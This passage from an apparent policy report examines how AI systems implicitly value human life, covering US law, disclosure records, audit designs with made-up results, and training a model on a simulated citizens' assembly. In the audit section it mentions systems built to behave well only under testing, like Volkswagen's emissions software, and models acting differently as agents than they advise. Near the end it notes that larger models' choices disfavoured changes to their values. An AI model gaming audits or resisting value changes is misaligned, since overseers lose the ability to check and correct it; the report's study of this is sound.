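American laws differ on whether an agency may count costs at all. Bull and Ellig (2019) distinguish statutes that tell agencies to consider both benefits and costs from those that mention only costs. A Supreme Court ruling quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* bars EPA from considering implementation costs when it sets national air quality limits. In another case, *Michigan v. EPA*, the court said that reasonable regulation ordinarily requires attention to both advantages and disadvantages, as Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing as Cost Analysis or Benefit Analysis* notes.

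US pipeline safety law requires the regulator to determine that a standard's benefits justify its costs. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down four pipeline standards because the regulator's cost-benefit analyses were inadequate.

A common value of $14 million per life could therefore determine whether a pipeline standard is adopted but have no legal role in setting the national limit on soot. Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) argues that cost-benefit analysis should be considered more openly in air pollution policy, now that further improvements cost more. Until Congress changes the law, an AI system that applied $14 million to both decisions would be consistent but would sometimes give unlawful advice.

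A common standard for driverless cars would have to set the value of an hour of people's time as well as the value of life, because the delay allowed per death prevented depends on both. A common figure would have little effect on a system that learned from past decisions, because such a system has no setting for the value of life.

### What a developer could publish

A developer or user can still work out what such a system's decisions imply. For a hospital alarm with a cut-off of 5%, the published record might look like this.

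| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | 5% risk of death |
| Cost of each call | $500 (range $300 to $800) |
| Share of deaths that a call prevents | 10% (range 5% to 20%) |
| Implied value of life | $100,000 (range $30,000 to $320,000) |
| Reason for the cut-off | the emergency team can answer 20 calls a day |
| Who chose it | the hospital's board, in March 2026 |

The range matters as much as the central figure. Here it spans a factor of more than ten, although the cost and the effect of a call are each uncertain by a factor of four or less. With a range this wide, two hospitals whose central figures differ by a factor of two may value lives equally.

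The record also needs to show whether savings have been subtracted from the cost. Robinson recommends counting savings as a reduction in costs, which keeps total costs comparable between analyses. If each call saves $200 in later treatment, its net cost is $300 and the implied value falls from $100,000 to $60,000.

The vendor knows how the software calculates risk, but the hospital chooses the cut-off and knows what a call costs, so each would have to supply part of the record. Other hospitals could use it to check whether they had accepted a default without thinking. A regulator could look for values of life far below the official figure. For a car, the most useful entries would be the hours of delay the software allows per death prevented, and whether it treats pedestrians and occupants alike. A carmaker could publish both without revealing its code.

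Robinson also wants a central collection of completed regulatory analyses, so that analysts can build on earlier work. A similar collection for AI systems would let researchers compare values of life across industries. It would also help a company looking for a system that uses a low value, so a regulator that accepts AI assessments would still need to specify which value companies must use.

Some existing rules require partial disclosure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the technical file for a high-risk system to explain what the system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its parameters. This file is for regulators, not the public, and the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

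In the United States, developers of certified health-record software have had to give hospitals information about certain predictive tools since January 2025, including how well the tools perform. The health department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. British government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Neither these two rules nor the European one requires anyone to calculate an implied value of life. But a regulator with the European file for a hospital alarm might be able to calculate it with little more than the cost and effect of a call.

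### Outrage and concealment

Companies risk looking callous if they publish such figures. In 1973 Ford analysts compared the cost of preventing fuel fires in rollover crashes, $11 per vehicle, with the value of preventing 180 deaths, about $200,000 each. They took the value per death from the US government's road safety agency. After journalists linked the analysis to fires in the Ford Pinto, the analysis became a well-known example of corporate callousness. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safest never to do the calculation.

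Outrage can also lead officials to keep a controversial value in a less visible form. After protests in 2003 over EPA's discount for older people, the White House told agencies to stop adjusting the VSL for age. The Circular still encourages them to consider life-years, with a higher value per year for older people. The Congressional Research Service gives an example in which an agency values each year at $400,000 for people over 65, who have 15 years left on average, and at $200,000 for younger people, who have 40. Preventing a death is then worth $6 million in the older group and $8 million in the younger one, even though the older group's value per year is twice as high.

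The usual reply is that a system's decisions imply a rate anyway, so secrecy mainly protects rates that people would reject. This is a convincing argument that disclosure serves the public interest, but companies would still have an incentive not to estimate their rates. A law that required companies to publish only the estimates they already had would reward those that had made none, so it would also have to require them to make one. Companies could instead report the estimate to a regulator in confidence, which would reduce the risk of outrage but leave patients and pedestrians unable to challenge the figure.

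American experience suggests that people object less to putting a price on small risks than to a price that is low or unequal. Departments update values of around $14 million every year with far less protest than the discount for older people caused. A hospital that published a value of $100,000 could expect more objections, and they might be justified if it used that figure only because nobody had changed the vendor's default.

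### Testing several systems at once

An audit does not depend on the developer's own estimate. For language models, an auditor could use the household safety measure described earlier and raise the tax until the model advises against it. The auditor would put the same choice to several models, asking for the advice as a memo, a table and a chat reply, and repeat each request many times. If *V*<sub>ijk</sub> is the value of life implied by system *i* in context *j* on attempt *k*, then

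ln *V*<sub>ijk</sub> = *m* + *s*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>ij</sub> + *e*<sub>ijk</sub>.

Here *m* is the overall average, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the system's difference from it, *c*<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of the context on that system, and *e*<sub>ijk</sub> is chance variation between attempts. Logarithms make a doubling count the same at $1 million as at $10 million. Made-up results, averaged over many attempts, show what the auditor would report.

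| System | Memo | Table | Chat reply | Geometric mean | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 million | $10 million | $12.5 million | $10 million | 1.6 |
| B | $2 million | $5 million | $12.5 million | $5 million | 6.3 |
| C | $16 million | $20 million | $25 million | $20 million | 1.6 |

The geometric means differ by a factor of four between systems, while the values within system B vary by a factor of more than six. An auditor who tested only chat replies would find the same value for A and B, and a twofold difference between the highest and lowest systems. An auditor who tested only memos would find an eightfold difference.

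The results should include models that never switch from yes to no, because leaving them out would make the systems look more alike than they are. The auditor should also run the test with the official VSL in the instructions. If the differences then disappear, organisations can solve much of the problem by supplying that figure.

An audit could also use paired choices, as *Utility Engineering* does. Its procedure selects the pairs likely to be most informative rather than asking about every pair, and it was more accurate than random selection for the same number of questions. This method would suit an audit of how a model values lives in many countries. For a value in dollars, raising a price is more direct.

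Cars and hospital alarms need a different test, with simulated junctions and artificial patient records. The auditor would have to convert seconds of delay and calls to doctors into money, using the same rates for every system so that the conversion itself does not create differences between them.

Even a careful audit would miss a lot. A model may advise one thing and do another when it acts as an agent. A developer could also train a system to behave well on the auditor's questions. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

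Audit questions that state the risk also fail to test how well a system estimates risk, which it often has to do in normal use. Two systems might both value a life at $10 million, but if one overestimates a danger tenfold, it will spend up to $100 million for each death it actually prevents. An audit based on stated risks would give both systems the same result. Measuring how much the values differ between systems also cannot show whether they are all too low.

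### Training a model on a citizens' assembly

Once an audit has found an unwanted value, a developer can try to change it by further training. Mazeika and colleagues tried this in *Utility Engineering* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They simulated a citizens' assembly by drawing profiles from US census data, including age, job, sex, income and ethnicity, and having language models play the citizens, discuss the questions and seek a consensus. They then trained Llama to choose between outcomes in the same proportions as the assembly.

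Before the training, Llama's answers matched the assembly's majority on 41.7% of test questions, which is worse than chance. Afterwards they matched on 79.6%. Its political bias also fell visibly. The experiment shows that fairly simple training can change a small model's stated preferences substantially, and that the change carries over to new questions.

But agreement on choices doesn't guarantee the right exchange rate. If a tenth of the questions concerned lives, the model could get all of them wrong and still score 79.6%. A developer who cared about the value the model places on life would have to measure it directly before and after training.

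Matching the assembly's proportions would represent a divided public accurately but make the safety policy inconsistent. If the citizens split 60 to 40 on a safety measure, the model would recommend it to six users in ten and reject it for the other four. The developer could make the model always follow the majority, but then the minority's view would have no effect on that question.

The method may also be harder to use on larger models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices were less favourable to future changes in their values. These choices were hypothetical and do not show that a model would resist training.

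Mazeika and colleagues chose a citizens' assembly because random selection makes it representative and discussion can reduce polarisation. But an American sample has no obvious authority over a model that people use in India or Britain. The right group also depends on the decision. NICE advises a tax-funded health service, and when it announced its new range, its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said the government should decide how much to spend on health. A driverless car can injure pedestrians who never chose the product, so the company's customers alone should not set the target.

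Simulated citizens are a weak substitute for real ones on this subject, because the language models that play them may already have the exchange rates that the training is supposed to correct. GPT-5.4's answers about life stories showed that a model can match people's choices without matching their exchange rates. An assembly of such models could therefore look representative and still value safety wrongly.

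A simulated citizens' assembly can consider thousands of questions, far more than a real one has time for. A developer could let real citizens settle the most important trade-offs, such as how much delay to accept per death prevented, and use simulated citizens for the rest. Before relying on the simulation, the developer should put some of the same questions to both groups and compare their exchange rates. Real citizens can also ask why a question leaves out pedestrians, or reject the choices on offer, and the developer would have to answer them.
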